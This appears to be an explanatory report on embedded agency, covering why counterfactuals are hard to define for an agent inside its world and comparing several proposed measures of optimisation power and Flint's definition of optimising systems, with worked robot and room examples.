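# Embedded agency: counterfactuals and optimisation when only one course of events happens

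## Why choosing is hard to define for an agent inside its world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about and act on. People and warehouse robots are both such agents, since they are made of the same kind of matter as their surroundings and obey the same physical laws. Most mathematical theories of rational action instead describe an agent that acts on its environment from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise without this assumption. One is that an agent inside the world performs only one action, which is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what "the best of the available actions" means.

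The ordinary picture of choice comes from decision theory and economics. An agent has a set of available actions, and a function f assigns to each action a the value of the outcome that a leads to. The agent picks

arg max f(a),

which is notation for whichever action gives f its greatest value. If turning left leads to $10 and turning right leads to $5, then f(left) = 10, f(right) = 5, and the agent turns left. The calculation uses both numbers, although one of them is the value of an action that the agent does not take.

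Demski and Garrabrant show when this works with Alexei, a character playing a video game. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but each game's code determines what every sequence of presses would produce, including the sequences he never enters. He acts on the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen. No part of Alexei is in the game, so he never has to work out what the game implies about his own next move. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) draw the same comparison for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Demski and Garrabrant treat as the formal version of Alexei.

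The other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her brain, where she deliberates, is part of that environment, and so is whatever she ends up doing. Unlike Alexei, who has a function whose inputs he can compare, Emmy has only a world in which she takes a single action.

Suppose Emmy turns left and gets $10. This gives one pair, (left, 10), and infinitely many functions f from actions to payoffs agree with it. If f(right) is 0 or 5, she chose well, and if it is 1,000, she chose badly, yet every event in the world is the same in all three cases. Restricting f to what really happens does not help, because a function with only one input reaches its maximum at that input. Any agent, or even a falling stone, would then count as doing the best thing available to it. Demski and Garrabrant describe applying arg max to a world as a type error, a programmer's term for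 giving an operation the wrong kind of input, because arg max needs a function from actions to values.

The usual picture is still dualistic: it separates the agent from its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning (learning from reward without a predictive model of the surroundings) treats an agent's rule of behaviour as separate from the world it inhabits. They propose instead an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else.

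### States, trajectories and policies

One could reply that physics supplies the missing function, because the laws of nature apply to any arrangement of matter and so also determine what follows if Emmy turns right. Assessing this reply requires a few definitions.

The state of a system is a full specification of it at one moment. Its configuration space is the set of all states that whoever describes the system thinks it can occupy. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and colleagues, 2022) defines this space as the range of values that the system's independent variables can take. For example, a door that is open or shut and a lamp that is on or off together have four possible states. A trajectory is one complete course of states through time. Roboticists use these terms in much the same way, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*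 (2026) distinguishes a path through configuration space from a trajectory, which adds the timing. If someone checks the door and the lamp at ten successive moments, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, conceivable trajectories. Only one of these, the realised trajectory, will actually happen, as Herrmann and colleagues stress.

A world is deterministic, on the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, if the way things are at one time fixes, as a matter of natural law, the way things go thereafter. For a world that moves in discrete steps, this means that there is a rule T with

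s(t+1) = T(s(t)),

where s(t) is the state at time t. Given a starting state, repeated application of T yields the whole trajectory, and no action appears anywhere in the formula. An ordinary decision problem has a different form,

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t)),

with an open slot for the action a(t). Because of the slot, one can ask about several actions from one and the same state.

The action slot in F is filled once the agent in the world has a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. If π is the policy and o(s) is what the agent observes in state s, then a(t) = π(o(s(t))). Substituting this into F gives a rule that leads from s(t) alone to s(t+1), which is a T again. Todorov (2025), in *Dynamical System Optimization*, builds a method on this step. Once someone has specified a policy, the agent and its surroundings form a single autonomous system, and one can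 tune the policy's parameters without referring to actions again. However, the person doing the tuning compares many such systems from outside, much as Alexei compares button presses, while Emmy is inside one of them.

So the laws do cover states in which Emmy turns right, but there are a great many such states. In some, her brain is different; in others, a gust of wind spins her round; and in others, the money is somewhere else and she has noticed. T yields a trajectory for each of these states, but it does not specify which one counts as the case in which Emmy turns right and everything else stays as it was.

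A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if some fact were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that if colonial powers hadn't invaded, the Americas would be very different. Much everyday talk of causes seems to rest on such claims. In another example from the encyclopedia, Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window shatters, while Billy ties his shoes at about the same time. Arguably the throw is the cause because the window wouldn't have shattered without it, but would have shattered even if Billy hadn't tied his shoes. The missing value f(right) is also a counterfactual, since it is what Emmy would have got if she had turned right.

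The problem also arises without determinism, though determinism makes it easier to see. In a world with chance, Emmy still performs only one action, and the values of the others are still missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the thesis that events will occur no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, an agent's deliberation can be one of the steps that bring the outcome about. The article also distinguishes determinism from predictability, arguing that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours could have the computing power to predict the actual future. Emmy may therefore be unsure which way she will turn, but resolving that uncertainty would not tell her what the other action would have led to.

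### Two robots that take the same note

In an example invented for this report, two deterministic rooms are identical except for the robot inside. Each room has a $10 note on the left and a $5 note on the right. The robot rolls in, turns one way, picks up the note there and stops. One room has a left-turning robot, which can only steer left. The other has a note-reading robot, whose camera reads both notes and whose circuits steer it to the more valuable one.

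| | $10 on the left (this happens) | $10 on the right (this never happens) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-turning robot | turns left, takes $10 | turns left, takes $5 |
| Note-reading robot | turns left, takes $10 | turns right, takes $10 |

The robots make the same movements and end up with the same money. They differ only in what they would have done if the notes had been swapped.

They also differ inside. An engineer who opened the note-reading robot would find a circuit that compares two numbers. But during the run that circuit receives one pair of inputs and produces one output, so calling it a comparison circuit is a claim about what it would have produced for other inputs. Looking inside gives the engineer good evidence for the right-hand column of the table, but the column is still needed.

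The robots perform the same action but have different policies. *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (2016) explains why planning theory needs this distinction. In practice, one can compute an optimal fixed list of actions only when the starting state is given and each action has only one possible result. Otherwise the decision maker needs a policy for every step. The room meets both conditions, so a robot that ignores the notes can do as well as one that reads them.

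### Selection and control

The word "optimisation" covers activities that relate to their alternatives in quite different ways. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had measured optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, asked what kind of space that is and argued for splitting the notion of an optimiser into selection and control.

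Selection is optimisation that can generate and score many candidates before settling on one. Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, is an example. It starts from a guess, works out which direction improves the score, takes a small step that way and repeats. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a short program that finds the square root of two by looking for the x that makes (x² − 2)² smallest. At the starting guess of 1, the score is 1 and the slope is −4. The program moves by a thousandth of the slope, to 1.004, where the score is about 0.984. It stops near 1.41421 after more than a thousand estimates. The poor estimates along the way do no harm beyond using computing time, since only the final output matters.

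Control steers a single course of events and cannot go back to try another. If a thermostat switches the heating on at three o'clock because the room is cold, it cannot return to three o'clock and run the afternoon again with the heating off. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets partial feedback from its sensors as it flies but "gets to traverse exactly one path". By contrast, *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes how a person could find the missile's target by selection if they had a device that could teleport them to any point in space and back.

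Selection avoids Emmy's problem because it actually evaluates its alternatives. The program computes the score at 1.004, and f is a formula in its code. Demski therefore considers the optimising power of a selection process fairly objective, since the candidates and scoring function are explicit and one can compare the output with a randomly drawn candidate. For a controller, someone has to define the counterfactual paths, and it is less clear what an un-optimised baseline would be. Someone may also have to guess the goal, because a controller need not represent it explicitly.

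Many systems do both. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each real game well and every move counts, but it picks each move by searching through many possible continuations. Suppose a third room contains a planning robot that simulates the room before it moves. The simulation returns 10 for a left turn and 5 for a right turn, and the robot then turns left, once. Inside the model there is a well-defined function from turns to values, so arg max can be applied to it.

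Giving Emmy a model too would not be enough to solve her problem, because the model only predicts a value for each action, and we still need to say what makes the prediction for an untaken action correct. If the simulation wrongly returns 0 for the right turn, the planning robot still turns left, takes the $10 and gets no sign of the error. It's worse if the simulation wrongly returns 3 for the left turn. The robot then turns right and takes the $5, just as predicted, and nothing in the run exposes the mistake about the left. (An agent that reasons about itself by formal proof can make this sort of mistake without any error in its logic.) Demski describes selection inside a controller as working on the map, while the controller is judged on the territory, meaning the true consequences of its actions. The search can do only as well as the model it uses.

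The border between selection and control is not sharp, and Demski tried several ways of drawing it. Quality of feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor does whether earlier choices alter later options. In the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem where a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown odds, the gambler's choices don't change the machines, but Demski still counts it as control because every pull wins or loses real money. He came closest with the difference between offline optimisation, where only the end result matters, and online optimisation, where each result along the way matters too. Natural selection doesn't fit this distinction neatly, since he classes it as selection although it runs more like an online process. He ended up inclined to think that selection and control may be two ways of analysing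 a system more than two kinds of system, and he said he remained somewhat confused about how decision theory applies to things in the world. The rough distinction is enough for the problem of the missing function, because an embedded agent is a controller when it acts, however much searching it does in its head.

### The observer's question and the agent's question

An observer or an agent might ask about courses of events that don't happen. The observer wants to know whether a system is optimising. Flint asks what identifies a process as optimisation, and considers whole physical systems, such as a team of builders together with their building site, or a computer running a program. An agent that is about to act wants to know what would happen if it did one thing or another.

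In the room, these questions require changing different things. The observer keeps the robot as it is and varies its surroundings, while the agent keeps the surroundings as they are and varies its own action. The observer might imagine swapping the notes and ask whether the robot would still end up with the $10. With an ordinary robot, the observer can actually test this by resetting the room and running it again, provided the robot in the second run counts as the same system, but nobody can reset and rerun the whole world.

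Suppose the $10 note is on the left and the $5 note is on the right. A working note-reading robot of this design does not turn right in that case, so it is unclear what it would get if it did. Its circuits might be faulty, in which case it would get $5, or the notes might be the other way round, in which case it would get $10. The observer's table does not show which of these possibilities the agent should consider.

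Demski and Garrabrant explain why the right answer to a decision problem looks easy from outside. Someone who writes down the problem describes a situation and then considers which agent to put into it. If one agent does badly, they try another. They have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which Demski and Garrabrant say is most of the work of defining the choice. An agent inside the situation sees what it does and what follows, but it cannot observe its own functional relationship with the environment.

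Demski and Garrabrant concede that counterfactuals may be subjective, but they do not conclude that there is nothing to get right. People offered $5 or $10 easily take the $10, even when they know beforehand that they will, and even if their best explanation for taking the $5 would be absurd, such as having gone blind. People therefore have some way of choosing that works, but nobody has managed to write it down as a general procedure for a formal agent.

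The gap matters to people who want to design agents or to recognise them. Telling an agent to "choose the best action" does not specify the values of the actions it will not take, so the designer's instruction is incomplete. An observer lacks a test for whether something is optimising. *Optimization*, a terminology guide from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reports wide agreement that optimisation is central to theoretical AI safety, but no agreement on exactly what it is. Loose definitions admit nearly anything. Herrmann and colleagues point out that if we ascribe to a rock a supreme preference for sitting where it is, the rock always maximises its utility. Narrowing what can happen is not enough to make something an optimiser either. A bottle cap holds in water that would otherwise run out in any direction, but *Defining optimization* notes that we would not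 normally call the cap an optimiser.

Biologists who explain organisms as optimal designs face the observer's question in their work. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) argues that a claim that living systems maximise some quantity X needs a mathematically precise definition of X and definite predictions that independent experiments can test. The left-turning robot shows why the predictions are needed. Everything the robot ever does fits the claim that it maximises its money, so only a prediction about what it would do if the notes were swapped could count against that claim.

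## Measuring optimisation against what would have happened by default

An observer who sees a single course of events can still ask how likely such a good result was without an optimiser. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned the answer into a number. His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a set of probabilities for those outcomes when nothing is optimising. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, call these probabilities the default distribution. They interpret them as beliefs about what happens if the optimiser doesn't act, or takes some default action. If x is the outcome that happens, its optimisation power is

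OP(x) = −log₂ P(x or better),

where P(x or better) is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as x. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best happens. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, and 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) puts it.

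Both robots in the example of the two rooms end up with $10, but the score for the same robot in the same room depends on the observer's default. If the default gives equal probability to $0, $5 and $10, the chance of doing that well is 1/3 and the score is 1.58 bits. Another observer might think that nearly any machine an engineer would put in the room picks up the larger note. If that observer's default gives $10 a 90% chance, the score is 0.15 bits. An observer who knows exactly how the robot works, and uses that knowledge as the default, gives $10 a probability of 1, so the score is 0 bits.

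Under any one of these defaults, the left-turning robot and the note-reading robot get the same score, because the formula depends only on the outcome. Averaging over both layouts of the notes would give them different scores. With the uniform default, the note-reading robot scores 1.58 bits in each layout, while the left-turning robot scores 1.58 bits in one and 0.58 in the other. But the swapped layout never happens, so the observer would have to add it to the calculation.

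### What the score can and can't reveal

We also need to constrain the preference ordering. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so an ordering that ranks the observed sequence first would credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation. In a comment on *Optimization*, Robin Hanson raised the general worry that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference. Yudkowsky's answer is that attributing preferences to a system has to help with prediction, so a message stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the message's own length. An ordering invented to fit the coin flips fails this test because it takes as long to state as the flips themselves and doesn't help predict the next 30.

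A high score can also mislead about whether an optimiser is present. Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes, but a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the formula has the same weakness as the p-value in statistics. It uses the total probability of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, but the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with and without an optimiser. Suppose we know in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimiser.

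The score also doesn't measure how good a result is or how hard it was to find. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argues that the bits don't show a solution's quality, since a solution that is vastly harder to hit may be only slightly better. A commenter there compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method. If a subtraction has one right answer among 1,024 candidates, and only one assignment of a formula's ten true-or-false variables satisfies it, solving either scores 10 bits against random guessing. A pocket calculator can therefore score as high as a far more capable program. For this reason, Yudkowsky treated effort separately from optimisation power, and suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

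### Putting utilities into the measure

An ordering records which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. With three equally likely outcomes, reaching the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, so they looked for one based on a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome.

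Utilities have no natural zero or unit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Those choices determine u only up to changes of the form αu + β, where α is positive. A measure of optimisation that changes when u is replaced by αu + β therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

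Earlier proposals could give different scores for the same preferences. In 2012 Alex Altair suggested tracking the rate at which expected utility changes, relative to its current size. In a two-distribution version, the score is the gain in expected utility divided by the size of the default expected utility. With the uniform default and utility equal to dollars, the robot's default expectation is $5 and it gets $10, for a score of 1. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes no preference, but it lowers the score to 5/105, or about 0.05.

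John Wentworth had connected utility with information differently, by converting u into a probability distribution. In the version that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use, each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power u. Maximising expected utility then amounts to minimising the average length of a message that reports the outcome in a code suited to that distribution. But the number of bits one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling u doubles the number of bits saved.

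MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own first attempt measured every utility from that of the worst outcome. It then asked what fraction of the default expected utility above this floor comes from outcomes at least as good as x, and took minus the logarithm. The choice of scale no longer matters, but the floor does. If utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely, reaching 4 scores −log₂(4/7), about 0.81 bits. Now add an imaginary outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero. The score rises to 1.58 bits, although nothing that could happen has changed. (They describe such additions as making the score arbitrarily low. Their formula in fact moves it towards Yudkowsky's score, but an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it at all.)

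### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

In a sequel later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. Let p be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes and q the distribution that the action brings about. The score depends on p, q and u, and they asked for these properties:

1. Continuity: the score has no sudden jumps as p, q or u changes gradually.
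2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying u by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to u makes no difference.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if a random device picks between two actions, the score of the mixture is the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.
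7. "Interesting and not weird": the measure should give insights that expected utility doesn't already give, and shouldn't break down when someone adds an irrelevant outcome.

They proved that the first six leave very little room. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average, under q, of a value v(x) attached to each single outcome, just as a lottery ticket's expected prize is an average over prizes. By strict monotonicity, v must rank all distributions by expected value exactly as u does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that v is αu + β for some positive α. Finally, the default itself has to score 0, and this fixes β. The result is

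score = α × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p).

Here α may depend on p and u but not on q. The two invariance conditions require α to shrink by half when u doubles, and continuity rules out jumps in it. A natural choice for 1/α is the gap in utility between two outcomes, such as the best and the worst. The robot with the uniform default then gains $5 on a scale $10 long and scores 0.5. (The theorem has to leave aside utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, because they offer no gap to use as a unit.)

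So any measure that meets the six conditions is the ordinary gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open that a subtler way of choosing α might still give an interesting measure. They call the result moderately strong evidence that the first six conditions conflict with the seventh, and suggest giving up one of the conditions.

Some of the six conditions may not be worth keeping. A reader who wanted to maximise expected income compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, so it scores higher under strict monotonicity, but the robbery may well be harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions are suited to measuring useful optimisation, and someone who wants to measure how difficult an achievement is would start from different conditions.

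Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity if we score an action by its average score over the outcomes it might produce, but it fails the other three conditions. Take three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a default probability of 1/3 each. An action that always yields 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. An action that yields 0 or 4 with equal chance has an expected utility of 2, but it scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. The worse action scores higher because the logarithm gives rare successes high scores, while how bad the failures are doesn't affect the score.

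Even more oddly, doing nothing scores higher on average than a sure 3 with the same numbers. A process that reproduces the default scores 0, 0.58 or 1.58 bits with equal probability, which averages 0.72 bits. Subtracting 0.72 from every score would put the default's average at zero, but the sure 3 would then have a negative score and still rank below the gamble.

Altair, in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, doubts that optimisation needs utilities. He takes optimisation to mean only that a system's state moves up an ordering. Agents need utilities because they choose between gambles. If states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ordering alone can't settle whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Altair argues that natural selection and gradient descent don't choose between gambles, since they only follow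 whatever improves the score or survives. On this view, the counterexample shows that Yudkowsky's measure is a poor guide to choosing under uncertainty, but doesn't count against applying the measure to a state that a system has actually reached.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea starts from a measure of disturbance that takes no account of goals: how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default. An action then gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do as well. In the version that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel work out, the disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions:

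D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x)).

The sum runs over all outcomes, and D is 0 only if p and r are identical. If q improves on the default, its score is the smallest value of D(p‖r) among all distributions r whose expected utility is at least as high as q's. Any disturbance beyond that minimum does not add to the score. For example, an action that only shifts probability between two equally good outcomes scores 0, even if it disturbs the world a lot.

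Suppose there are just two outcomes, failure and success, and the default gives each a probability of 0.5. An action that raises the chance of success to 0.75 scores

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.21 bits.

If the action makes success certain, failure has probability 0, so the first term and the score are both infinite. This infinite score also shows why convex-linearity fails. If a coin flip decides between leaving things alone, which scores 0, and guaranteeing success, which scores infinity, the chance of success is 0.75. The mixture scores 0.21 bits, but the average of the two scores is infinite.

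Garrabrant's approach needs a negative part for actions that make things worse than the default. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the smallest disturbance that would raise expected utility back to its default level. In the earlier example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, this produces the ranking that Yudkowsky's measure failed to give. The distribution closest to the default with an expected utility of 3 is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), so the sure 3 scores about 0.14 bits. The gamble between 0 and 4 has a lower expected utility than the default's 7/3, and it scores about −0.02 bits.

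The infinite score for certain success is awkward, though, because every robot that is sure to get the $10 has an infinite score, as long as the default leaves some chance of getting less. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence would avoid this. Raising an even chance of success to certainty would then score 1 bit, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that other notions of disturbance are available.

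Garrabrant's measure also requires more information than Yudkowsky's formula, which can score the one outcome that happened. Because Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, its score can't be broken down into scores for single outcomes. The observer therefore needs the distribution that the action leads to as well as the default distribution, and a single run of the robot provides neither.

### Where the default comes from

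Every measure so far takes p as given. Counting possible outcomes and treating them as equally likely is not a neutral way to get p, because the result depends on which outcomes are listed. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics are broken, all ranked below those in which they hold. Anything would then look like a superb optimiser. In the robot's room, adding 1,021 such outcomes would turn a one-in-three success into a one-in-1,024 success, raising the measured optimisation from 1.58 bits to 10.

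Weighting the outcomes by how likely they are removes the absurd ones, but it requires knowing the weights. Another commenter considered getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Under a good default, a taco would be less probable in the desert, so getting one there would count as more optimisation. But knowing that it is less probable already amounts to knowing that it is harder to get, which is close to what the measure was meant to determine. The commenter concluded that constructing the right default is "the entire problem".

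Yudkowsky noted that the default probabilities an observer assigns depend partly on the observer's own abilities. A person who sees a solution at once will give it a high default probability, and therefore little credit, even if a chimpanzee would find the problem very hard. Similarly, a win by the chess computer Deep Blue scores low if the default already assumes Deep Blue's skill, but high if the default is random legal moves.

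Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, raises a further difficulty with Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he believes that his friend is capable and is trying to get there. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we compare the drive with one in which the car turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route gets there in time, the friend scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't expect the car to turn at random. If we used his actual beliefs as the default, a timely arrival would score almost nothing.

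The default therefore has to leave out the friend's competence and keep everything else, including the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski objects that we must draw a boundary around the agent before we can selectively forget it. He suspects that any general procedure for doing so would contain an "agency detector". If that's right, we can use the measure to check how well a known agent is doing, but not to find agents.

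Even when everyone agrees on where the agent is, the score depends on what replaces it. If the robot is removed and nothing takes its place, nobody picks up either note, so the default probability of $10 is 0 and the score is infinite. If the replacement is a robot that turns left or right at random, the score is 1 bit. *Robust Constraint*, an unsigned work in progress, describes a related dilemma about the default. If the system includes the agent, the probabilities already reflect the agent's influence. If it excludes the agent, the observer is in effect altering the world from outside, which is itself a counterfactual operation.

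People seem to manage this kind of forgetting. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* described judging a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Sometimes forgetting is unnecessary. A walker who climbs a hill expecting natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses can use their beliefs from a moment earlier as the default. Demski accepted that people can often make these comparisons usefully, but doubted that the comparisons can be formalised satisfactorily without relying on something else to detect the agent.

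Demski's own proposal instead uses the observer's actual beliefs, so the observer never has to pretend that the agent isn't there. Suppose Alice and Bob both think that a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and Bob then looks at it. Alice endorses Bob's belief if, on learning that he gives heads a probability of p, she would give it p as well. Demski extends this to decisions. Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice were she pursuing that goal herself.

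Endorsement has drawbacks too. It gives only a yes or a no, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives a degree. Demski suggested ranking agents by whose choice Alice would still follow after hearing the other's, but a commenter found a case in which this ranking isn't transitive. Suppose Y and Z both look at a hidden coin and report it. Y is wrong 25% of the time and Z 1% of the time, while X reports only whether Z was wrong. Alice follows Y over X and Z over Y, but she doesn't always follow Z over X, because X may reveal that Z made a mistake. Another commenter asked whether a strong chess player would fail to recognise a weaker one as an agent. Demski replied to a similar worry about children that one can judge them from the standpoint of a less informed or more limited observer, but this again requires choosing a baseline.

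Alice also needs the missing function f from actions to values, because working out what she would do in Bob's place requires the value of every action he might take in each way the world might be. Demski notes this himself, and says it feels a bit weird to suppose the world is a certain way and then imagine a different action in it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a measure within causal models and Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process lists the available actions separately from the states of the environment, so whoever writes one has already drawn Demski's circle.

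### An observer who knows everything

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, thought it strange that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimised. He argued that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimiser. The robot that scores 0 bits for a fully informed observer is an example. Baker compared the measure to defining atoms by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which one might well be able to calculate without having said what an atom is.

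One reply distinguishes knowledge of the optimiser from knowledge of the default. Suppose someone builds a room-tidying robot and believes that, without it, the room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. The score stays the same even if the builder knows every detail of the robot's program, because the default is what would happen to the room without the robot. If the builder becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the score rises. On this account, the bits measure the difference between the world and a counterfactual, and more information can increase or decrease this difference.

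This answers the complaint that knowledge always drives the score to zero, but the score still depends on the observer's ignorance. In a deterministic world, someone who also knew everything about the room without the robot would give tidiness there a probability of either 0, which makes the score infinite, or 1, which makes it zero. The builder gets a finite score of 11 bits because they are somewhat uncertain whether the room would be tidy without the robot.

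The same reply suggests using a controlled experiment to avoid imagined worlds. The experimenter sets up the messy room twice and records what happens with the robot and without it. This works well for rooms, but the experimenter still has to decide what "without the robot" means, and at these odds it would take about 2,048 runs without the robot to see one tidy room on average.

A different reply gives up the idea that the measure defines optimisation. Yudkowsky presented the number as how surprised one would be by an event on the hypothesis that no optimisation processes were around. One can calculate with this hypothesis without believing it. An observer who knows that the robot is an optimiser won't be surprised by its success, but can still work out how surprising the success would be under the hypothesis. In the exchange with Baker, a commenter compared this with length. We can say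 how much of an object there is by giving its length, but "a thing that has length" is not the definition of an object. This commenter proposed defining optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering.

It is not unusual for a useful description to become unnecessary once we know enough. A commenter on *Vingean Agency* (2022) gave the example of a helium balloon. We can predict that it will rise from the densities of gases and Archimedes' principle or, with enough computing power, by calculating from the underlying physics. With that calculation we would no longer need Archimedes' principle, but it would still be true. Yudkowsky likewise allowed that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and not need to mention the brain's goals.

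On this reading, Baker's objection doesn't apply to the measure, because a fully informed observer can still compute a score from a less informed hypothesis. Demski's objection still applies, because "no optimisation processes around" specifies a definite set of probabilities only after someone has decided which parts of the world are optimising and what would be there instead. Flint tries to avoid this step by defining optimisation in terms of systems that reach the same end from many starting points.

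## Optimisation as reaching the same end despite disturbances

*The ground of optimization* treats the optimiser and the thing it works on as a single physical system, so that defining optimisation does not require imagining the world without the optimiser. On Flint's definition, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of states, the target set, from any state in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and it continues to do so despite perturbations. Both sets are parts of the system's configuration space. A perturbation, or disturbance, is a change that someone or something makes to the system's state while it is running.

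Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with their materials, a blueprint, food, beds and a power supply. The basin of attraction is the set of arrangements with usable materials and builders able to work, and the target set contains those with a house that matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day. But scrambling all the atoms in the chamber would destroy the builders and take the system out of its basin.

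Many physical systems don't recover like this. If someone moves one of several balls bouncing around a billiard table, the balls will probably come to rest in quite different places. A satellite that gets a push settles into a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint classes neither as an optimising system.

### A program that recovers from tampering

The square-root program repeatedly replaces its estimate x with x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). Flint points out that someone could overwrite the estimate with a debugger while the program is running, and it would still find the square root of two. Suppose the estimate has reached 1.3 and someone changes it to 3. The slope, 4x(x² − 2), is 84 at x = 3, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later ones fall steadily towards 1.41421. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, whatever caused it. The tampering changes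 every later estimate and perhaps the number of steps, but the final answer is the same to within about a billionth. Most software is far more fragile. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to handle a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

The basin for this program is smaller than Flint takes it to be, because it doesn't include every number the variable can hold. Any estimate between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the right answer. At exactly 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.41421, the other solution of x² = 2. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimates grow without limit. The program also can't recover from every change to its other variables. For example, setting the step size to zero freezes the estimate permanently.

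A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant. Overwriting 1.3 with 3 puts the program in the same state as if it had started from 3, so whatever holds for every start in the basin also holds after this disturbance. Without the clause, an optimising system is a system with an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from a range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close. But the clause matters if disturbances keep coming. If someone resets the estimate to 3 after every step, each disturbance leaves the program inside its basin, but the estimate never gets below 2.916.

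### The ball, the robot and the tree

A ball in a valley with a single lowest point is also an optimising system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. But a barrier across the slope stops it, and it wouldn't roll at all if someone turned it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A capable robot would lift the ball over the barrier, so the system now recovers from more kinds of disturbance. Flint sees the difference between the two cases as a gradual increase in robustness, with no sharp line between them.

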